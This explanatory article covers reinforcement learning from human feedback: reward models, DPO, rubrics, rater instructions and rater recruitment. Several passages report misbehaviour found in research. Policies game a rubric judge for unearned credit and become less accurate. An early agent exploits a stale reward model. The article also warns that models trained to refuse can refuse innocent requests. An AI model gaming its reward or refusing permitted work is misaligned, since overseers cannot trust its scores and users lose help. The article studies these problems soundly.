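# Human Feedback as a Training Signal for AI, and the Idea of a Shared Human Judgement Oracle

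## How human judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of their output. A developer has a model write two or more responses to the same request and pays people to say which is better. The developer then fits a second model to those choices, uses it to score new responses, and trains the first model to write responses that score well. Researchers showed in 2017 that the method worked on simulated robots and video games. By 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic were using it to turn raw language models into assistants.

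*Rater*, *annotator*, *labeller* and *crowdworker* all mean a person, usually paid, who makes the judgements. The model being trained is called the *policy*. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries different actions and adjusts itself to get more of a numerical reward.

### Why the signal comes from people

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on pages from the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) contrasts that goal with what users want, a model that follows their instructions helpfully and safely.

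Developers can narrow the gap by giving the model good answers to imitate, but this method has weaknesses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) noted in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the usual imitation objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, since both depart from the human-written text. The objective also trains the model to reproduce every demonstration, including bad ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A good model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers about the topic.

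Some tasks can be scored by a formula instead of by human judgement. A chess game has a winner, and a program passes or fails its tests. For summaries, researchers had long relied on ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the overlap between a machine's summary and a human's. Stiennon and colleagues called it a rough proxy, and when they trained one model to raise ROUGE and another to please raters, people preferred the second model's summaries. Physical tasks can also be hard to score by formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behaviour that earns the reward but isn't what anyone wanted.

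*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) suggests that some intentions may have no precise formulation, in which case a system can only learn them from examples. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, gives the example of two poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different language model. Most readers will have a favourite within seconds, but hardly any could state the rule they used.

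Few of those readers could have written either poem as quickly, and the method depends on that difference. Leike and colleagues assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train a system to do things they cannot do themselves. For example, a person who could not steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip joint by joint can still see which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

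Judging an answer is not always easier than producing one. Checking a bare yes or no can be as hard as answering the question, although Leike and colleagues argued that judging becomes easier again when the answer must include an explanation. They also expected some tasks to be too complex for people to evaluate unaided, and proposed using models trained on easier tasks to help. The case for human feedback is therefore strongest for the tasks that *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes, where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise.

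### From responses to comparisons

The usual starting point is a language model that has already had some training on demonstrations. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that Ouyang and colleagues built from GPT-3, about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers served this purpose. The result matters later as the *reference model*, the point from which the policy should not stray too far. (The demonstration stage is optional. Bai and colleagues had none, and regarded feedback collection, preference modelling and reinforcement learning as the only essential steps.)

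The developer draws a prompt $x$ and has the model respond to it several times. The responses differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A rater reads two of them and chooses the better one. The record of that choice consists of the prompt, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$.

Studies collect comparisons in different ways. Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie between two clips, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. Ouyang and colleagues had each rater rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36. Pairs from the same ranking are far from independent, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together as though they were separate judgements, the model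 trained on them overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in one training step prevented the overfitting.

### Fitting the reward model

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than anyone can afford to buy, so training can't rely on a person to judge every response the policy writes. Instead, people judge a small share, and a *reward model* supplies the rest. Christiano and colleagues, for example, got by with human feedback on less than 1% of their system's interactions.

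It is usually a copy of the language model with one alteration. The developer removes the last layer, which gives the probabilities of the next token, and puts in a layer that gives a single number, $r(x,y)$, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Raters never supply such numbers. They only choose between responses, so the developer needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

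$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between A's score and B's. In chess, a gap in Elo points similarly predicts how often the stronger player wins. Bai and colleagues equate a difference of one unit in reward-model score with about 174 Elo points.

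Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the choices that raters really made look as probable as possible. The quantity to minimise, averaged over all the comparisons, is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A 73% of the time. If the rater chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31. If the rater chose B, which the model gave a 27% chance, the loss is 1.31. Training then raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, and the change is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability.

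| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted share preferring A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The last column shows why the scores don't grow without limit when people disagree. If raters pick A in 73 of 100 comparisons, a score gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss (about 0.58). A wider gap would slightly reduce the loss on those 73 comparisons but increase it by more on the other 27.

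The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the result, and a score of 2 has no meaning on its own. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0.

The 73% figure can be checked against human judgements. Bai and colleagues took comparisons that their reward model had not seen, grouped them by score gap, and counted how often the higher-scoring response had won. The predictions of a reward model fitted only to judgements of helpfulness closely matched the actual win rates. A model fitted to both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, meaning that higher-scoring responses won a little more often than it predicted. This is decent evidence for the formula on responses like those in the training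 data, but they also reported significant failures when training pushed scores much higher.

Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted the formula by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. In Bradley-Terry, the chance of an "incorrect" choice approaches zero as the score gap grows, but people misread and misclick at a steady rate even when the answer is obvious. With the adjustment, the formula predicts a 71% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring option when the gap is 1, and never more than 95%.

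### Training the policy against the score

With a reward model in hand, the raters can go home for a while. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm in the early work on language models was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small. The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises

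$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the policy behaves exactly like the reference model, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model would rarely give. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

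Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It preserves some variety in the policy's answers, which might otherwise collapse into one type. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is more likely to be accurate. Far from that text the scores mean little, and a policy optimised too hard against them can score higher while its responses get worse, a problem called over-optimisation.

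The size of $\beta$ matters more than its modest place in the formula suggests. Rafailov and colleagues restate a known result: the policy that exactly maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model gives each of the two earlier responses, whose scores differ by 1, half the time, then with $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives A 73% of the time, the same share as among the raters. With $\beta = 0.5$ it gives A 88% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it gives A 99.995% of the time. Users would then almost never see B, even though B won 27 of every 100 comparisons. This happens because the objective rewards the higher-scoring response, and only the penalty preserves any of the division of opinion among raters.

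Once the policy changes, its responses change too, and the old comparisons describe them less well. So developers often collect fresh judgements on the new policy's responses (*on-policy data*) and refit the reward model. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the comparisons come from the beginning of training. In the video game Pong, their system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so volleys went on forever.

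*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents this sequence as the classic pipeline. Its version for reasoning tasks replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Elsewhere, developers often have another AI model do some of the judging. The reinforcement learning stage is the same wherever the reward comes from.

### Direct preference optimisation

The pipeline requires a reward model, a policy, a reference model, and an algorithm that constantly needs fresh samples. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the same comparisons to train the policy without a separate reward model.

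The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy above. That formula turns scores into a policy. Taking logarithms and rearranging runs it backwards, and turns a policy into scores:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The quantity $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It runs over every possible response, so computing it is hopeless. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives

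$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The developer can calculate every term from the policy and the reference model. Training raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, each relative to its starting value, and makes the largest updates for pairs that the policy currently has in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting was needed, because a simpler version without it could make the model degenerate.

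In the worked example, with $\beta = 0.1$, a score gap of 1 corresponds to the policy multiplying the odds of A over B by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. An increase of roughly 5% in the probability of each token is enough to do this over 200 tokens, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities.

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and simple dialogue. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats DPO as the leading member of a family of direct methods, and groups them with RLHF under the broader name of preference fine-tuning. It is less clear whether skipping the separate reward model makes the results worse. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions,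 training with or without a separate reward model produces the same policy, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of scoring rules. This is because a reward model cannot add information to the preference data. But the paper also surveys academic, industrial and open-source studies in which training with a separate reward model repeatedly gave better results.

After testing several explanations on a summarising task, they favoured one that returns to Leike and colleagues' assumption that recognising a good response is simpler than writing one. If that is true, the comparisons are enough to learn a reward model that recognises good responses, and reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that produce responses the model rates highly. They claimed only to have found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. *Understanding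 the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) adds a theoretical reason for caution by showing that when the policy is too limited to represent the ideal behaviour but the reward model is adequate, the two-stage method still finds the best available policy, while DPO may miss it. Both methods learn from the same human comparisons, so errors in those comparisons affect both.

### From backflips to assistants, 2017 to 2022

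Learning from comparisons was already an established research topic when Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled it up to deep neural networks in 2017. Their raters compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long and spent three to five seconds on each pair. With 700 human comparisons, the system performed nearly as well on a set of simulated robotics tasks as it did with the true reward. In the best-known result, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. The researchers judged these clips themselves. For the Atari games, which took around 5,000 comparisons each, the team estimated that the human labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing $25.

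*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text and added the drift penalty to the reward. People chose the best of four continuations. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and released 64,832 comparisons, about seventy times the number used for the backflip. Raters preferred the summaries from their feedback-trained 1.3-billion-parameter model to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation. Part of the gain came from longer summaries. Adjusting for length reduced the preference for the feedback-trained models by about 5 percentage points.

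In 2022 the method moved from single tasks to general assistants. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts. If every ranking was complete, the rankings contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, but far fewer independent judgements. The reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Raters preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

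Anthropic used about 162,000 comparisons to train its assistant, which Bai and colleagues described a few weeks later. Raters talked with the model and chose between two replies at each turn, and the team mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The first of three batches, from the initial model, had 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmfulness. The second had 52,000 on helpfulness and 2,000 on harmfulness, using responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several. The last 22,000, all on helpfulness, came from policies that the team retrained roughly every week for five weeks.

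### The oracle behind the raters

A *human judgement oracle* is an idealised service that takes any question of judgement and returns what suitable people would answer. No such service exists. In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers a certain kind of question correctly without showing how. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues used a small "synthetic oracle" that always preferred whichever clip had earned more reward in the underlying game. They could build it only because the games came with a score. Where there is no score, raters take the oracle's place. A full specification of a human judgement oracle would have to define who counts as suitable and what makes an answer right.

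The pipeline ignores those matters and treats its raters as if they were one person. The reward model's inputs are a prompt and a response, but not the rater's identity. Bai and colleagues gave every comparison in their data equal weight. Leike and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow and considered a single user. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model reflected the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Swamy and colleagues remark in a footnote that Bradley-Terry is not a reasonable assumption once the data pools many raters, as it must at scale. The score gap of 1 could describe a hundred raters who each choose A about 73% of the time, or a hundred raters of whom 73 always choose A and 27 always choose B. The reward model fits the same proportions in both cases, and training then produces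 the same policy.

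## Choosing what to ask the raters

A reward model needs only a winner and a loser for each prompt. Raters could also report how clearly the winner won, what was wrong with the loser, or that both answers were useless. The team has to decide in advance which of these to ask for, because nobody can recover the reasons for a choice from a record of which answer won.

### Prompts and responses

Raters can only judge the model's responses to the prompts it gets, so the team chooses the prompts first. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues wanted requests like those of real users, but few people were sending instructions to GPT-3 at the time, so labellers wrote the first prompts. Once an early InstructGPT model was running, its users supplied about 26,600 of the 33,000 prompts in the training rankings. The team took at most 200 from any one customer. Nearly half of the customer prompts were requests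 to generate text, and about one in eight was an open question.

A rater who judges answers to a stranger's prompt has to guess what the stranger wanted. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. Raters can instead write the prompts themselves. In *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template from Mercor, a company that recruits experts for such work, experts write open-ended questions in their own field and then rank the answers. This removes the guesswork, but people may favour answers that agree with the views in their own question. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, leaves open whether different people should write the prompts and rank the answers. Splitting the jobs makes long conversations impractical, since someone has to choose a reply at each turn before the conversation can continue.

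Everyday prompts seldom expose rare failures. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave raters one rule at a time and asked them to get Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent that could search the web, to break it. These raters got Sparrow to break the rule more often than raters who were looking for harm in general. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which the general raters rarely tried to elicit even though their instructions listed it. But in at least 19 of 566 dialogues, the general raters found harms that no specific rule covered.

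The next choice is how many responses to show raters at once. A comparison needs at least two, and InstructGPT used longer rankings to collect comparisons faster. Glaese and colleagues showed four, two with evidence from a web search and two without, so that a single choice also taught the model when to search. During training they added a random reply from another conversation to each comparison, which taught the reward model to give lower scores to off-topic answers without taking any more of the raters' time.

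A comparison doesn't show whether all the responses are bad. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often only better than the alternatives, not correct. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) let raters answer that neither response was valid, and excluded those judgements. Glaese and colleagues asked raters to flag sets in which every response was poor, then used the flags to train the reward model to score those responses below zero.

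### One pair of answers in three formats

Suppose a user writes: "I've taken ibuprofen for my back every day for a week and now my stomach hurts. What should I do?" Answer A tells the user to stop the ibuprofen, take paracetamol instead and see a doctor if the pain continues. Answer B tells the user to stop the ibuprofen and get urgent help for black stools or vomiting blood, which are signs of bleeding, but then suggests aspirin for the back. Answer A leaves out the important warning about bleeding, and answer B recommends another drug that can irritate the stomach and make bleeding worse.

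If raters are asked "which is better?", a rater might choose answer A over answer B even though A is missing a warning. The data would record only that A beat B, so a policy that learns to write like A may learn to leave the warning out.

If the rater scores each answer from 1 to 5, both might get a 3. Those scores show that neither answer is good, but no longer show which one the rater prefers.

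With a rubric, the rater (or a model) marks each criterion as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. On that scheme a four-item rubric could look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
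| Tells the user to stop taking ibuprofen | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Suggests paracetamol for the back pain | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids recommending aspirin or a similar drug | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Score (weight met, divided by total weight of 2.9) | | 0.66 | 0.59 |

In symbols, with $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ equal to 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

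This record shows what each answer got wrong, and a policy can reach a score of 1 only by combining the good parts of both. But the ranking depends on made-up numbers. If the team raises the weight of the bleeding warning from 1.0 to 1.3, B wins by 0.63 to 0.59.

### Comparisons, ratings and written reasons

A choice between two answers gives at most one bit of information. Asking raters how much better the winner is gives more for little extra effort. Lambert describes a five-point scale, which runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie, so the rater has to favor one answer. Bai and colleagues used the eight-point scale but trained their reward model only on which answer won.

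Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA tested whether the extra information was worth keeping. Three to five raters saw each pair of responses. They rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, marked which they preferred on a six-step scale with no option for a tie, and wrote down their reasons. The team then trained several reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is roughly the percentage of prompts on which the reward model picks the better response.

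| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Preferences, winner only | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted preferences | 93.7 |
| Written reasons followed by a verdict | 88.1 |

The margin and the weight are two ways to use the strength of a preference, $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

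$$\text{loss}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big), \qquad \text{loss}_{\text{weight}} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

When the scores of a "much better" pair already differ by 3, the loss with the margin is still 0.69, the same as for equal scores without a margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The weight doesn't require a particular gap between the scores, but counts the pair three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one. For reward models with no earlier training on ratings, only the weight improved on using only which response won.

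Preferences did about as well as ratings once they included how strong each preference was, and using both did better than using either alone. One likely reason is that ratings are coarse. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, like the two 3s above, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. But the same people gave both ratings and preferences, one straight after the other, so the experiment can't show how people would judge if they only rated or only compared.

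Ratings have a practical advantage that the table doesn't show. A reward model trained on them gives scores with a fixed meaning, here from 0 to 4, so a team can discard every training example below a chosen threshold. The scores from Wang and colleagues' best preference-trained model, which ranged from −33.5 to about 2.7 on RewardBench, have no fixed meaning and can't be used this way.

The written reasons were the disappointment. They averaged about four sentences each, so they must have taken raters a while, and the reward model that learned to write such reasons before giving a verdict came last. A version that learned to name only the winner scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues suspect that writing a comparison is simply a harder task than scoring one response at a time, and they caution that their raters wrote freely, on only about 6,600 tasks. Reasons are still useful to the people running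 the project. Some raters, for example, wrote that the two responses were equal although the form had no such option, which a team would never learn from the scores alone. (Written criticism from experts can also help to train models that judge, a use that belongs with AI feedback.)

### Judging one rule at a time

Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful". Answering took too much speculation about how someone would use the text, so the researchers switched to narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class.

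Glaese and colleagues built Sparrow's training around questions of this kind. They wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". Raters tried to make the model break a rule, then reported whether it had. To test this design, the researchers had raters judge the same dialogues against specific harm rules and against one general rule about harm. Raters agreed more on the specific rules, scoring 0.53 against 0.37 on a measure that corrects for chance. The specific labels also produced a better classifier. A classifier given the rule as part of its input scored 0.85 at detecting whether a dialogue broke any rule, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while one trained on a single "unsafe" label scored 0.77. With half of the training data, the gap widened to 0.81 against 0.69. The experiment used only 538 dialogues, so the exact figures are uncertain, but needing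 less data is valuable because raters have to read abusive text to produce it.

In reinforcement learning, the reward was the preference score plus the average estimated probability that the reply had followed each rule. The team first rescaled both parts because they had different ranges. If a reply has a 1% chance of having followed one rule and certainly followed the other 22, its average falls only from 1 to 0.96. To choose among several finished replies, Glaese and colleagues instead multiplied the probabilities and took the 23rd root, which gives 0.82 in the same case.

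The answers to separate questions can also conflict. Many of the people who chose the better reply had never seen the rules, and may have picked replies that broke them. Training on preferences alone made Sparrow more popular but also made it break more rules. A rule about single replies also cannot catch a pattern across thousands of them. For example, Sparrow might never write that women make poor scientists and still hardly ever mention a woman scientist. On some tests, its training increased its reliance on stereotypes.

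### Rubrics

Sparrow's rules were the same for every conversation, whereas a rubric is usually written for one prompt. With rubrics, the human work shifts from judging answers to deciding what a good answer contains. A model can then check any number of responses against the rubric.

Gunjal and colleagues tested this on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 3,500 of the conversations. The model generated 16 responses to each prompt, or about 56,000 in one pass through the data, and GPT-4o-mini gave each response an overall score from 1 to 10. The researchers varied the help this judge received. The table gives the trained models' results on 1,000 other conversations.

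| What the judge had besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The judge used the rubric to assign a score directly. Gunjal and colleagues also tried the weighted sum from the ibuprofen example, which they found easier to interpret but generally a little weaker.

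These gains may be smaller than they look, for two reasons. HealthBench grades with rubrics, which favours models trained on rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini both assigned the rewards and graded the paper's main HealthBench results. In a related experiment, rubrics also raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% in relative terms over plain ratings. That gain is much smaller, but it doesn't depend on a judge's subjective grading.

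The worry about the judge was justified. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on the first study, trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger models recheck its marks. In training on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% early on to 65% by the end. With a better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of the errors, the largest group, came from the judge giving full credit when a response met only one of a criterion's two requirements. "Tells the user to stop ibuprofen and suggests paracetamol" would be a bad rubric item for this reason.

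A better judge can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare the trained model with the original, those who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those who judged without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The ibuprofen rubric has the same problem, since no item deducts points for a false claim about dosage or for ten paragraphs of padding.

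Teams can't avoid writing a rubric for each prompt by using one list for all of them. Gunjal and colleagues tried a fixed list of generic criteria, and it did poorly. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that general rubrics were hardly better than chance at predicting which of two research reports people preferred, while rubrics from a model trained on human preferences were right about 65% of the time. Several projects now try to make rubrics harder to exploit. The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at every training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

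The best evidence on rater time comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge AI-written legal work, alternating between rubrics and pairwise choices from one task to the next. A model had been instructed to make each piece excellent, good or intermediate. Scoring one piece with a rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes, and comparing two took 1.9. The comparisons also matched the intended order of quality more often, in 67% of cases against 54% for rubrics.

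This result is weaker evidence against rubrics than it looks. The better pieces were usually longer. After running 300 follow-up comparisons with the lengths reversed, the researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share holds for the main result, adjusting for length would lower the 67% to about 56%, close to the rubrics' figure, although length may have helped the rubric scores too. The rubrics also predated the study and were not written to detect the differences that the instructions created. Yang and colleagues did not train models on either kind of judgement. Comparisons look like the cheaper way to find out which answer experts prefer, but a rubric is worth the expense when someone needs to know why they prefer it, or when a model has to score thousands of new answers.

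### Writing the instructions

Whatever the format, raters need to know what "better" means. Ouyang and colleagues published the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, and they remain a good template. They first describe the task, then define *helpful*, *truthful* and *harmless*, with short examples of each. A helpful answer, for instance, addresses the question the user meant to ask and doesn't assume that "football" is the American game.

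Next, raters were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks. The one exception was that a much more helpful answer could win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine, law or lending. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

Other teams rank the criteria differently. Wang and colleagues put following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. Mercor lists helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues themselves put helpfulness first while collecting the training data, so they trained the model by a different standard from the one they used to grade it. They explained that putting harmlessness first in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they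 left for later. Risks vary by application, and a model that learns to refuse may start refusing innocent requests. A team writing instructions today should list what the model should decline and tell raters to mark down a refusal of anything else.

Raters need a procedure for judging factual errors, as well as guidance on how to rank them against other flaws. Wang and colleagues told raters to search the internet when unsure, to prefer an answer that challenged a false premise, and to prefer an admission of uncertainty when a question had no definite answer. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a user who asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. They wanted the model to reject the premise rather than answer "it's not totally clear".

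The two teams disagreed on ties. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged them for outputs of similar quality. Wang and colleagues forbade them, to stop raters from avoiding a choice, and told raters to prefer the shorter answer when all else was equal. Many of the ties then became disagreements between raters. In 22% of pairs, the raters' forced choices averaged out to zero, and the team dropped those pairs from training.

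General principles always leave gaps, so raters also need worked examples of hard cases. Wang and colleagues gave examples for each strength of preference and explained the reasoning. In one, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. Both responses are wrong, and the ruling is that neither is valid. Without that ruling, a rater might have rewarded the less absurd mistake. The ibuprofen pair is another hard case. Under the InstructGPT rules, a rater would ask which answer is more likely to hurt someone, but sensible people could disagree about whether a missing warning is worse than a bad drug. The team should decide, add the pair and the reasons for the decision to the instructions, and record which version of the instructions each judgement followed.

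### Effects of the interface

Raters respond to the layout of the screen as well as to the answers. In the study by Wang and colleagues, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The team couldn't tell whether raters favoured the response they read last or whether stronger models had written more of the second responses. Showing each pair in random order, and recording that order, would separate the two explanations.

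The timing of a question can change the answer too. Before showing raters any replies, Glaese and colleagues asked them whether Sparrow should search the web. In 7% of cases the rater said yes but Sparrow gave no evidence. In about half of those cases, the rater agreed after seeing the reply that evidence would not have been useful. When the team asked how trustworthy the model seemed, it made every reply take at least six seconds so that speed would not affect the ratings.

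Lambert calls the design of these interfaces more an art than a science, since researchers have done little to measure how small changes affect people's choices. Some precautions are easy. Wang and colleagues asked for a tool that displayed tables and lists properly, because raters can't judge formatting from raw symbols. In the InstructGPT interface, labellers rated each output separately from 1 to 7 before ranking them all, so they had to open every answer before they could rank it.

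## Recruiting raters and running the collection

Once a team has written the questions and instructions, it has to find raters. It can post the work on an open crowd platform, pay a vendor to supply and manage the raters, or use its own staff.

### Crowds, vendors and staff

On an open crowd platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a team posts small tasks and strangers sign up to do them. This is usually the quickest and cheapest way to reach a lot of people, and it suits questions that almost anyone can answer, such as which of two clips looks more like a backflip. But the team has to do all the screening, training and checking, and it knows very little about the raters.

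A managed vendor does that work for a fee. Lambert treats finding one as the normal first step in buying preference data. A vendor can put hundreds of people on one project, but the team loses contact with them. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese feature from 凤凰网, describes a project on which managers called the lab only "the client". A rater in that position can't ask the researchers what an unclear instruction means. The vendor may also work for the lab's competitors.

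Vendors differ in quality too. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models of that name, reports that data from different vendors and platforms could produce markedly different models. A team that can afford it should buy a small batch from each of two vendors before signing a large contract with either.

In-house raters can ask questions in person, and they suit confidential work and the hard cases that go into the instructions. Christiano and colleagues judged their own backflip clips, which was practical for 900 comparisons but wouldn't be for a million. In-house raters may also share the researchers' tastes, so a sensible compromise is to have them write the test questions and review samples while outside raters do most of the judging.

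### Screening

Meta gave its candidates four tests. The first took 50 minutes and covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing. The second had 42 questions across sensitive topics, answer ranking and answer writing, and candidates had to match Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers that the team had already assessed, and passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the last, they wrote responses to at least six prompts, and the team marked the responses by hand.

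Selecting raters for agreement with Meta's staff removes people who misread the instructions, but also people who understood them and prefer different answers. If the remaining raters agree with one another, some of that agreement comes from how they were selected.

Some vendors now use an AI system for the first interview. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes video interviews in which an avatar assesses technical knowledge along with pace, pronunciation and the number of "ums". Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. A low acceptance rate isn't evidence that the interview picks good judges, and speaking fluently is a different skill from noticing an error in a contract.

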